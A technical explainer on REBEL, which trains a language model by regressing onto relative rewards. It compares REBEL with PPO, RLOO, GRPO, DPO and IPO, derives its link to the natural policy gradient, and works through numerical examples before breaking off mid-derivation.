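# Policy optimization by regression onto relative rewards: REBEL and its successors

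## Background on training a language model against a reward

REBEL, short for "regression to relative reward based RL", is an algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of training a language model. In that stage, the model writes answers, a scoring function gives each answer a numerical reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *REBEL* as a simpler replacement for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard choice at the time. Each REBEL update is a least-squares fit on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The fit is based on a formula that several rival algorithms also use.

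### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, it writes a response y = (y_1, …, y_m) one token at a time, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of its token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

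ln π(y|x) = ln π(y_1|x) + ln π(y_2|x, y_1) + … + ln π(y_m|x, y_1, …, y_{m−1})

The symbol π denotes the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. One pass of the network over a finished response yields every term of the sum, so the log-probability of a given response takes little compute to evaluate and differentiate. There are too many possible responses to list, however, and much of the mathematics below avoids the need to list them.

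In most reinforcement learning problems, an agent passes through a series of states, and chance affects where each action leads. In text generation, the next state is always the text so far with the chosen token added, so Gao and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) examined whether this simplification hurts performance. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, once with the whole response as the action and once with each token as an action, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with reference summaries. The win rates were 70.7% and 70.4%, respectively. On a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the whole-response version did better by a wider margin, 55.3% to 52.3%. The two versions also differed in other details, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the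 simplification, but it gives no sign that performance suffers.

### Where the reward comes from

A reward model is a second network that learns from human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model ties their choices to a score r(x,y):

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the comparisons, where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. The reward network r is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

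This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A gap of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, whatever the individual scores are. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Comparisons can therefore determine only the relative reward, r(x,y) − r(x,y').

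In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a more direct source, an automatic check of correctness. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a separate kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A recent example is *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools. Its dataset pairs each question with a known answer, and a rule-based verifier supplies the reward. Such a reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It avoids the errors of a learned score, but it is available only where a program can check whether an answer is right.

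### The KL-regularized update

Training a language model only to maximize a learned reward tends to make its responses worse. Ahmadian and colleagues note that text loses coherence when training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for such a penalty: a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

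The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and the current policy π_t, KL(π‖π_t) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the log-ratio ln π(y|x)/π_t(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The KL-regularized update picks as the next policy π_{t+1} the one that maximizes, for each prompt,

E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − (1/η) KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_t(·|x))

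The number η is the step size. A large η makes the penalty light and permits a big change. The problem has an exact solution:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y))

We can see why by substituting the solution back into the objective, which becomes (1/η)[ln Z(x) − KL(π‖π_{t+1})]. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_{t+1}.

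Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and η is 1. The update multiplies the probability of every correct response by e, about 2.72, and leaves the wrong ones unchanged. The probabilities then sum to 1.17, which is Z(x), and dividing by it raises the chance of a correct answer to 23%.

Many accounts of training from human feedback penalise distance from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The algebra is the same as with a reference that moves each round, but a moving reference allows many short steps to add up to a long distance from the starting model. To stay near the starting model, one can subtract a multiple of ln π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) from the reward, where π_ref is the fixed reference, as Ahmadian and colleagues do.

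The obstacle is the partition function Z(x), the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of the Llama 3 model as 128,000 tokens. With that vocabulary, there are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) has a term for each of them, as well as for every response of any other length.

Z(x) is also the average of exp(ηr) over responses drawn from π_t, so it can be estimated by sampling. But Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that the estimate can be highly unstable when the penalty is light and the samples are few. For example, if one response in a hundred is correct and η is 10, Z(x) is about 221. Eight samples will contain no correct response 92% of the time, and the estimate is then 1. If they contain exactly one, the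 estimate is about 2,750, and more correct responses raise it further, so eight samples never give an estimate close to the true value.

Repeating the exact update, with each new policy as the anchor for the next, is mirror descent. If the reward is fixed, the factors exp(ηr) multiply from round to round, and the policy in the first example goes from 10% correct to 23%, then 45%, then 69%. Gao and colleagues list theoretical guarantees for the case where prompts and responses are few enough to store in a table. After T rounds, the policy's expected reward is below the best policy's by at most order 1/T. This bound depends on the number of possible responses only through its logarithm, and the expected reward never falls from one round to the next. A language model cannot follow this procedure exactly, because all prompts share one set of weights and adjusting them to raise one response's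 probability also changes the probabilities of others.

### Four algorithms

REINFORCE is the oldest and plainest approach. It samples a response, computes the gradient of ln π(y|x) with respect to the model's weights, multiplies it by the reward and takes a step in that direction. The result is correct on average but noisy. If all rewards lie between 8 and 10, for instance, every sampled response gets a push upward, good or bad. Subtracting a baseline, a number that does not depend on the response, reduces the noise and leaves the average gradient as it was. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the algorithm samples k responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the other k − 1. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) applies the same estimator to responses that contain a chain of reasoning before the final answer. For two responses y and y', the RLOO gradient is

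½ (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) (∇ln π(y|x) − ∇ln π(y'|x))

The update raises the better response and lowers the worse one, in proportion to the relative reward. Two responses with equal rewards contribute nothing.

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. This reduces the sampling needed, but after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated the batch. To correct for this, PPO weights each token by ρ, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the generating policy. The objective for a token is min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where clip confines ρ to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once it has become more than 20% more likely. The expected reward comes from a value network,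 which predicts the eventual reward from each partial response. Lambert describes this network as an additional copy of the model with its own training loss.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each response's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns it to every token in the response as the advantage. It then applies PPO's clipping. As Lambert observes, the leave-one-out advantage is the distance from the group mean times k/(k − 1), where k is the group size, so RLOO and GRPO have nearly the same baseline. The division by the standard deviation matters more, because in a group of two with unequal rewards it removes the size of the gap and preserves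 only which response scored higher.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues took the closed-form solution, with a fixed reference model as the anchor, and solved it for the reward: r(x,y) = (1/η)[ln π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + ln Z(x)]. Because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

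−ln σ( (1/η) [ ln π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − ln π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Training is then ordinary classification on a fixed set of comparisons. The labels are binary, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one, and in the standard form the data are not updated as the policy changes.

### The trouble with PPO

When the reward comes from a learned model, PPO keeps up to four large networks in memory: the policy, the value network, the reference model for the KL penalty, and the reward model. The policy and the value network both need training. Gao and colleagues find it odd that the field relied on this design. PPO was developed for continuous control, where small networks start from random weights and noisy gradients can ruin them, whereas a language model is already competent when reinforcement learning begins.

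They also object to clipping. Once a response's ratio leaves the permitted range in the direction of the update, its gradient drops to zero, but nothing pulls the ratio back, and updates on other responses can push it further out. Clipping therefore doesn't guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one, and it discards part of each batch. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and turning it off slightly improved the results.

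It is less certain how much all this hurts PPO's final quality. In the summarization experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO won 67.6% of comparisons against the references, while RLOO with four samples won 77.9%. Yet Gao and colleagues report 77.6% for PPO on the same task at the same model size, citing Huang and colleagues. The evaluations may not match fully, but a ten-point gap between two versions of PPO suggests that results depend heavily on the implementation. This supports the complaint about heuristics more than the claim that PPO is a weak optimizer.

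The memory argument is also weaker than it was before 2024, because RLOO and GRPO need no value network and a rule-based verifier removes the need for a reward model. Lambert adds that many setups for reasoning tasks now switch off the KL penalty, which makes the reference model unnecessary too. But neither RLOO nor GRPO is designed to reach the closed-form solution of the KL-regularized update. Both take gradient steps, and the learning rate and, in GRPO, clipping control the step size. DPO starts from the closed form but is limited to binary labels and a fixed dataset. REBEL also starts from the closed form, and it fits the numerical difference in reward between responses sampled from the current policy.

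## The regression objective and the REBEL algorithm

REBEL turns the closed form of the KL-regularized update into a loss that training can minimize without knowing Z(x).

### From the closed form to a loss

Taking the logarithm of the closed form and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = (1/η) [ ln π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x) + ln Z(x) ]

Rafailov and colleagues used the same inversion for DPO, with a fixed reference model where π_t stands here. The equation holds for every response if π_{t+1} is the exact update. A network with one set of weights θ for all prompts cannot usually satisfy it everywhere, so Gao and colleagues look for the weights that come closest, and they measure closeness by the squared difference between the two sides:

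( r(x,y) − (1/η) [ ln π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) + ln Z(x) ] )²

The reward and the log-ratio are easy to compute for any given response, but ln Z(x) is harder to compute. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an approximate formula for the error when ln Z(x) is estimated from samples. If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an estimate from n samples has a standard deviation of about √(e^{η²σ²} − 1)/√n. Reducing that to 0.1 takes about 170 samples per prompt when ησ is 1, and about 810,000 when ησ is 3.

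Such errors add noise and can also push the policy in the wrong direction. At the start of a round all log-ratios are zero, so the loss above raises a response's probability if ηr exceeds ln Z(x) and lowers it otherwise. An estimate of ln Z(x) that is much too high therefore lowers the probability of good responses along with bad ones. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023), a paper on scheduling computations, reports that when a second network was trained to predict ln Z, a wrong prediction could reverse the gradient. The approach did poorly when ln Z varied widely between inputs.

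The way out is that ln Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. We can write the equation once for y and once for another response y' to the same prompt, and subtract:

r(x,y) − r(x,y') = (1/η) [ ln π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − ln π_{t+1}(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x) ]

The unknown term has cancelled. Squaring the mismatch between the two sides gives the REBEL loss for a pair:

ℓ(θ) = ( (1/η) [ ln π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − ln π_θ(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x) ] − [ r(x,y) − r(x,y') ] )²

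The reward now enters only as a relative reward, which is also all that a reward model can learn from human comparisons.

When y and y' are independent draws from the same distribution, the average of this loss is twice the variance, across responses to the prompt, of the difference between (1/η) times the log-ratio and the reward. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* derives a similar loss differently. Each sampled trajectory implies a value for ln Z, and these values all agree when the network is correct, so training minimizes their variance. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the cancellation to K responses by subtracting from each response's value the mean over the other K − 1. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) applies the subtraction without an anchor policy. Zero loss then makes a response's probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward, regardless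 of how likely the response was before.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. A earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and η is 1. Then Z(x) is 0.5e + 0.3 + 0.2, or about 1.859, and its logarithm is about 0.620.

| Response | Reward | Probability under π_t | Probability after the exact update | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.380 |
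| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.161 | −0.620 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.108 | −0.620 |

The log-ratio of A exceeds that of B by 1, their relative reward. B and C have equal rewards and equal log-ratios, so they keep their old proportion of three to two. The loss is therefore zero on every pair.

Conversely, only this update gives zero loss on every pair. Let a be the log-ratio of B. Zero loss on the pair B and C means that C also has log-ratio a, and zero loss on A and B means that A has log-ratio a + 1. The new probabilities are 0.5e^{a+1}, 0.3e^a and 0.2e^a. They must add up to one, so 1.859e^a = 1 and a = −0.620, as in the table.

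Gao and colleagues give the general version. If the loss is zero for every pair, then (1/η) times the log-ratio minus the reward has the same value c(x) for all responses to a prompt. Therefore π_θ(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(ηr(x,y)) exp(ηc(x)), and since probabilities sum to one, exp(ηc(x)) must equal 1/Z(x). A language model's output layer always produces probabilities that sum to one, so the policy is normalized without computing Z(x).

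This argument requires zero loss on every pair. Suppose a batch contains only the pair A and B. Zero loss then fixes only the ratio of their new probabilities, at about 4.53 to 1. Probabilities of 0.655, 0.145 and 0.2 for A, B and C satisfy this, but so do 0.082, 0.018 and 0.9, where A has become much rarer and most of the probability has gone to C, a worthless response. Pairs that include C would rule out this second outcome. For a real language model, a batch holds at most a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so the result depends on how well the fit generalizes to responses outside the batch. The regret bound therefore assumes a small average error instead of zero error everywhere.

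### The algorithm

Gao and colleagues, who presented REBEL at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, give the algorithm in a few lines of pseudocode:

1. Take as inputs a reward function r, a class of policies (in practice, a network with adjustable weights θ), a base distribution μ and a step size η.
2. Start from an initial policy π_0, usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.
3. In each round t, from 0 to T − 1, draw prompts x from the training set. For each prompt, sample y from the current policy π_t and y' from μ, and obtain both rewards.
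4. Choose the weights θ_{t+1} that minimize the sum of ℓ(θ) over all the pairs, and use the resulting policy as the anchor for the next round.

The base distribution μ can be a fixed dataset, such as the responses from instruction fine-tuning, or the current policy. With a dataset, one response in each pair is existing text, which may be better than anything the policy would write by itself. Gao and colleagues call this hybrid training. With μ = π_t, both responses are new, and the cost is two generations per prompt. They chose this option for their summarization experiments. (Some later methods drop the second response and use an estimated baseline.)

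Step 4 requires an exact minimum, which can't be found in practice for a large network. The implementation instead makes several passes over each batch with AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent. For summarization, it made four passes over each batch of 512 prompts. Although η is called a learning rate in the pseudocode, it is separate from the optimizer's learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these runs. η determines how far apart the log-ratios should end up, while the optimizer's rate determines how fast the weights move toward that target.

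The effect of the repeated passes is visible in the gradient. For one pair, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

(2/η) · e · ( ∇ln π_θ(y|x) − ∇ln π_θ(y'|x) )

where e is the part of the relative reward that the log-ratios do not yet account for. At the start of a round the log-ratios are zero and e is the whole relative reward. The direction is then the same as for RLOO with two samples, so with plain gradient descent and a single step per batch, REBEL would be RLOO with a different scale.

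The two methods differ from the next step on. The error e shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios grows, and it changes sign if the policy overshoots. Suppose several steps have taken the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. The log-ratios of A and B now differ by 2.2 where the target is 1, so the next step on that pair makes A less likely. PPO's clipping would only set the gradient to zero at such a point. Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing in RLOO, but in REBEL they push the ratio of the two responses' probabilities back to its old value if updates on other pairs have changed it.

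The KL penalty built into the loss acts only within a round. To keep the policy near the starting model, Gao and colleagues subtract a second penalty from the score RM(x,y) that the reward model gives:

r(x,y) = RM(x,y) − γ ln π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)

The summarization experiments used γ = 0.05 and a fixed reward of −1 for any summary longer than the 53-token limit. The penalty weighted by γ contains π_t, not the policy being trained, so it is constant for each response during a round and does not complicate the regression.

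Putting this reward into the closed form shows what the penalty does:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^{1−ηγ} π_0(y|x)^{ηγ} exp(η RM(x,y))

With η at 1, as in those runs, each exact update would take a weighted geometric mean of the current policy (95%) and the starting model (5%) and then apply the score. Without the second penalty, the odds in favor of A would grow by a factor of e every round, without limit. With the penalty, exact updates settle at a policy proportional to π_0(y|x) exp(RM(x,y)/γ). This policy solves the KL-regularized problem anchored to the starting model, with a penalty weight of 0.05. Measured by differences in log-ratio, the updates get halfway there in about 14 rounds. In a later experiment with Llama 3, which ran for only three rounds, Gao and colleagues set γ to zero.

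### Binary labels and constant margins

DPO substitutes the inverted formula into the Bradley–Terry model. This removes both Z(x) and the reward from the loss, so the only remaining information about the reward is which response won. Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with an iterative version of DPO that differs mainly in the loss. It samples two responses from π_t, uses π_t as the anchor, and labels the response with the higher reward as the winner. For A and B the label is the same whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 0.01 and 0. The loss also keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, however large the gap already is. If the policy already gives A a probability of 0.9, the DPO gradient on the pair A and B still pushes A up, though less strongly, whereas REBEL's gradient would push it down. How far the policy moves under DPO therefore depends largely on the number of gradient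 steps and the learning rate.

DPO loses less information about the size of the reward gap when the labels come from people who disagree, because the proportion of votes reflects that size. If annotators prefer y to y' 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2 under the Bradley–Terry model, the average DPO loss on the pair is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 2η. A label computed from the sign of a reward difference is always the same for a given pair, so repeating it adds no information. The case for REBEL's numerical target is therefore strongest when a reward model or verifier scores the responses.

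Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a variant of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it in a form that, with η as the inverse of the penalty weight, becomes

( ln π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − ln π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) − η/2 )²

This closely resembles the REBEL loss and has a finite target, but the target is η/2 for every pair, whether one response is slightly or much better than the other.

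Constant margins also conflict with one another. Suppose that annotators always prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Each pair has the target η/2, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, so no policy can fit all three targets. The least-squares fit has a gap of η/3 for A over B and for B over C, and 2η/3 for A over C. REBEL's targets never conflict in this way because the reward difference between A and C is always the sum of the other two differences.

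The compromise still carries some information about degree, because over many comparisons IPO's effective target is graded too. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses an online form of IPO whose target is η times the difference between the two responses' win rates against a pool of opponents, and proves that training on single wins and losses gives the same gradient on average. If A, B and C are equally common in the pool and a response scores half a win against itself, their win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and the differences match the gaps above. But two win rates can never differ by more than 1, however far apart the rewards are, and the gap between A and B depends on which other responses are in the pool.

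*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* also shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model strongly favors the worse response, because the margin η/2 is too small to overcome the initial bias. A single REBEL round has the same limitation. If the better response starts at 1% and the worse one at 50%, their log-probabilities differ by 3.9. With a relative reward of 1 and η at 1, one exact update reduces this difference by 1, so the worse response is still more likely. Each later round starts from the new policy and reduces the difference by 1 again, so the better response is ahead after four rounds (if there is no second penalty). If the anchor stays fixed at the reference model, the target stays the same after the first round, and more training cannot change the order.

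### Earlier regressions on reward differences

Two papers from February 2024 contain nearly the same loss as REBEL. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, derived it for diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. The probability of a finished image is intractable, but the probability of the whole sequence of steps is a product of simple terms, so they applied the KL penalty to sequences. They then wrote down the closed form, subtracted the equations for two images with the same prompt and squared the mismatch. They also proved that the loss is zero exactly when the model is optimal. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that PRDP's derivation is the same as DPO's.

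The proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP) algorithm samples images from a recent snapshot of the model and uses all the pairs they form. The smaller experiments use 16 images per prompt, which gives 120 pairs. Only 15 of the 120 reward differences are independent, since the rest follow from these by addition.

The log-ratios in PRDP always compare the model with the original pretrained one. Minimizing the loss directly was unstable, and the images soon degenerated into noise. Deng and colleagues fixed this with PPO-style clipping, which removes the incentive to move far from the latest snapshot of the model.

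With this addition, on 45 prompts, PRDP scored 0.347 on HPSv2, a learned measure of how much people like an image. DDPO, a method based on PPO, scored 0.340, and the model before training scored 0.286. With more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP scored 0.318 on a sample of the training prompts, while DDPO fell to 0.246, below the 0.269 of the model before training. These results support combining regression with clipping, but they come from images, so they provide little evidence about whether the squared loss alone would be stable on text. A separate comparison tested the value of fresh samples, with the same total number of reward queries and gradient updates. Training on new images from the latest snapshot took about 10 of its 100 epochs to match the final score of training on a fixed set of images from the pretrained model.

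Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), working with language models, observed in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* that DPO and two related methods use only the order of the rewards. Their example has three responses, two with almost the same reward and a third with a very different one. A method that uses only the order may place the middle response closer to the wrong neighbor. They attributed this to the substitution step, which eliminates the reward along with Z(x), and proposed subtraction to eliminate Z(x) alone.

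Their loss, value-based calibration, also divides the reward gap by the standard deviation of the rewards among the responses sampled for the prompt, so that prompts with widely spread rewards do not dominate. In effect, each prompt gets its own step size, and a small gap counts for more when the responses have similar rewards. The anchor is the supervised fine-tuned model, which also generates all the training responses in advance. Mao and colleagues attribute that choice to limited computing resources. With a penalty weight of 0.05, a reward gap of one standard deviation corresponds to a difference of 20 between the log-ratios, and the policy has to reach that full difference by training on responses from the starting model. They report that a model with 2.8 billion parameters did better with this loss than with the order-based methods on both dialogue and summarization.

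REBEL measures log-ratios from the latest policy π_t, while the two earlier methods measure them from the starting model π_0. Contrasting REBEL with Mao and colleagues' method, Gao and colleagues argue that if the reference stays fixed at π_0, successive policies can move around inside a region centered on π_0, and it is hard to prove that they converge or improve from round to round. With π_t as the reference, an exact fit is equivalent to a step of mirror descent, for which such proofs exist.

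Moving the anchor affects how the policy reaches its final solution more than what that solution is. In the three-response example, three exact rounds with η at 1 bring A's probability to 95%, and so does a single round from the starting model with η at 3. Once the second penalty is part of the reward, REBEL's exact updates converge to the solution of a fixed-anchor problem. If every regression were perfect, a fixed-anchor method would reach that solution in one round and stay there. The moving anchor's advantage therefore depends on the regressions being imperfect, as they always are for a language model. Each REBEL round has to fit only a modest change, on responses sampled from the current policy, and the regression target itself limits the step size, whereas PRDP needed clipping to limit it.

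## The link to the natural policy gradient

If REBEL solved each regression exactly, it would carry out mirror descent. A neural network can only approximate that update, and the classic approximation is the natural policy gradient (NPG), which Kakade introduced in 2001. Gao and colleagues prove that one step of a standard least-squares method, applied to the REBEL loss, is an NPG update. They therefore describe REBEL as a generalization of NPG that scales to large models. However, their training runs use a different optimizer, and the first gradient on each batch is the one RLOO would compute.

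### The Fisher matrix and the NPG update

An ordinary gradient step limits how far the weights move, but two steps of equal length can change the policy by very different amounts, depending on their direction. The natural policy gradient (NPG) instead measures a step's size by how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

Let δ be the change in the weights, and let s(y) be the score, which is the gradient of ln π(y|x) with respect to the weights at the current policy π_t. The score averages to zero over the policy's own responses:

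E_{y∼π_t}[s(y)] = Σ_y π_t(y|x) ∇ln π_t(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π_t(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The Fisher information matrix is the average of the score times its own transpose:

F = E_{x, y∼π_t}[s(y) s(y)ᵀ]

For a small step, the log-ratio of a response is about s(y)ᵀδ, so δᵀFδ is the average squared log-ratio.

NPG takes the KL-regularized objective and replaces both of its terms with Taylor expansions around the current weights. The expected reward becomes a constant plus gᵀδ, where g = E[s(y) r(x,y)] is the policy gradient. The KL divergence is zero at δ = 0 and has zero slope there, so its expansion begins with the quadratic term ½δᵀFδ. The approximate objective is

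gᵀδ − (1/2η) δᵀFδ

It is largest where Fδ = ηg, which gives the NPG update:

δ = η F⁺ g

F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which yields the shortest solution if there are several. (Gao and colleagues write the KL expansion without the factor ½, but their update has the size that the ½ produces.)

Suppose a policy chooses between a correct and a wrong response, has one adjustable parameter for each, and gives the correct one a probability p of 1%. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the log-odds of the correct response by only about 0.02, because the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p). NPG divides this factor out, so with η = 1 it raises the log-odds by 1 whatever the starting probability.

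But NPG is hard to compute for large models. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the REBEL experiments, F would have about 5 × 10^19 entries. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, computes only the products of F with vectors instead of the full matrix, but Gao and colleagues consider even this too computationally demanding for modern generative models. NPG is still useful in theory. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), for instance, analyzes NPG to learn about the training of language models, on the grounds that PPO and GRPO also limit how much the policy changes at each update.

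### From the REBEL loss to NPG

The Gauss–Newton method solves nonlinear least-squares problems. It replaces each prediction with its linear approximation at the current weights, solves the resulting linear problem exactly and moves to the solution. In Claim 1, Gao and colleagues state that a single Gauss–Newton step on the REBEL loss gives NPG.

Take both responses from π_t, and write s, s', r and r' for their scores and rewards. The linear approximation to the difference of the log-ratios is (s − s')ᵀδ, so the problem is to minimize

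E[ ( (1/η)(s − s')ᵀδ − (r − r') )² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives the normal equations:

E[(s − s')(s − s')ᵀ] δ = η E[(s − s')(r − r')]

Multiplying out the left side produces E[ssᵀ] and E[s's'ᵀ], which both equal F, and the cross terms E[ss'ᵀ] and E[s'sᵀ]. For a given prompt, the two responses are independent, so the average of each cross term is the product of two average scores, both of which are zero. The matrix on the left is therefore 2F.

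On the right, E[sr] and E[s'r'] both equal g. The cross terms E[sr'] and E[s'r] vanish because each contains an average score. What remains is 2Fδ = 2ηg. Since the score has mean zero, we can also subtract the policy's average reward for the prompt without changing g. With A(x,y) as the reward minus that average, the shortest solution is

δ = η F⁺ E[∇ln π_t(y|x) A(x,y)]

This is the NPG update, and it does not depend on pairing. If we fitted each log-ratio separately to r(x,y) − b(x), for any function b of the prompt, the linearized problem would have the same solution, again because the score has mean zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, likewise describe NPG as having a squared-loss form closely related to a group of such losses. The choice of b matters only beyond the linear approximation, where pairing removes the need to choose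 it.

Claim 1 also covers hybrid training, where y' comes from a fixed dataset. One cross term on the right-hand side then remains, and it supplies the policy's average reward as the baseline for the dataset response. Both the matrix and the gradient become averages over an equal mixture of π_t and the dataset distribution μ. The update still has the form of NPG, but the averaged gradient is no longer the gradient of the policy's expected reward. It pushes up the probability of any dataset response whose reward exceeds the policy's average, even if the policy would almost never write that response.

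### A check on the three-response example

In the earlier example, the prompt has responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 0, and η = 1. We now give each response one parameter and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the policy gradient is (0.25, −0.15, −0.10).

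Multiplying F by the vector of advantages gives this gradient, so the advantages solve the NPG equation. Adding the same number to all three parameters does not change the probabilities, and the pseudo-inverse gives the solution that sums to zero, (0.667, −0.333, −0.333). A's parameter rises by 1 relative to the other two, and the new probabilities are 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108, the same as after the exact mirror descent update.

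Plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 would give probabilities of 0.594, 0.239 and 0.167. It lowers the ratio of B to C from 1.5 to 1.43, although both have a reward of zero, because B is more likely and so has a larger gradient.

NPG, mirror descent and exact regression give the same update here because the difference between two log-ratios is exactly linear in the parameters. Gao and colleagues give a broader case, in which π(y|x) is proportional to exp(θᵀφ(x,y)) and the features φ are fixed. If the reward is also linear in those features, one Gauss–Newton step reaches the mirror descent update. In a transformer, the features change with the weights, so the linear approximation's error grows with the step and the three updates differ.

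### The partner's reward as a baseline

Claim 2 is a version of the result for N sampled pairs:

δ = η F̂⁺ · (1/2N) Σ_n (s_n − s'_n)(r_n − r'_n)

Here F̂ estimates the Fisher matrix from the sampled responses. The rest is the average of the two-sample RLOO gradients, in which each response's reward is the baseline for the other. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a paper on training language model agents, explains that such a baseline introduces no bias because, given the other responses, a response's score still has mean zero, so its product with their rewards averages to zero. It notes that this argument fails once one divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

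Gao and colleagues infer that relative rewards reduce variance, but whether they do depends on the rewards. Suppose the three rewards are 9, 8 and 8. Without a baseline, a two-sample estimate of the gradient for A's parameter has a standard deviation of 3.0. Using the other sample's reward as the baseline lowers this to 0.25. But if the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the same baseline raises the standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.25. A single sample's reward is a noisy baseline, and it helps most when all rewards share a large offset.

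The formula only approximates the least-squares solution. For a finite sample, the matrix in the normal equations is the average of (s_n − s'_n)(s_n − s'_n)ᵀ. The proof replaces this matrix with 2F̂, which drops the cross products of s_n and s'_n. These products average to zero only in the limit of infinitely many pairs.

The error can be large. For a single pair, A and B, the shortest exact solution changes the three parameters by (0.5, −0.5, 0), which gives the correct gap of 1 between the log-ratios. If F̂ is the average over both responses, the formula in Claim 2 changes the parameters by (1.333, −0.667, −0.667). The gap is then 2, and C also becomes less likely relative to A, although C was not in the batch.

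The gap doubles because the formula solves a different regression, which fits the log-ratio of y to r − r' and the log-ratio of y' to r' − r. Over many partners, r − r' averages to the advantage of y. With one partner per response there is no averaging, and the two targets differ by 2(r − r'). This doubling occurs whenever the sampled scores are linearly independent, as one would expect with 512 pairs and billions of weights. Claim 2 becomes accurate when samples greatly outnumber parameters, but language model training has far more parameters than samples. The baseline interpretation still holds because the right side of the normal equations is exact.

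### Several steps on one batch

Gao and colleagues train with AdamW and never compute F. To see what their procedure does, write d and d' for the two log-ratios and expand the square in the REBEL loss. Multiplied by η/4, the loss is

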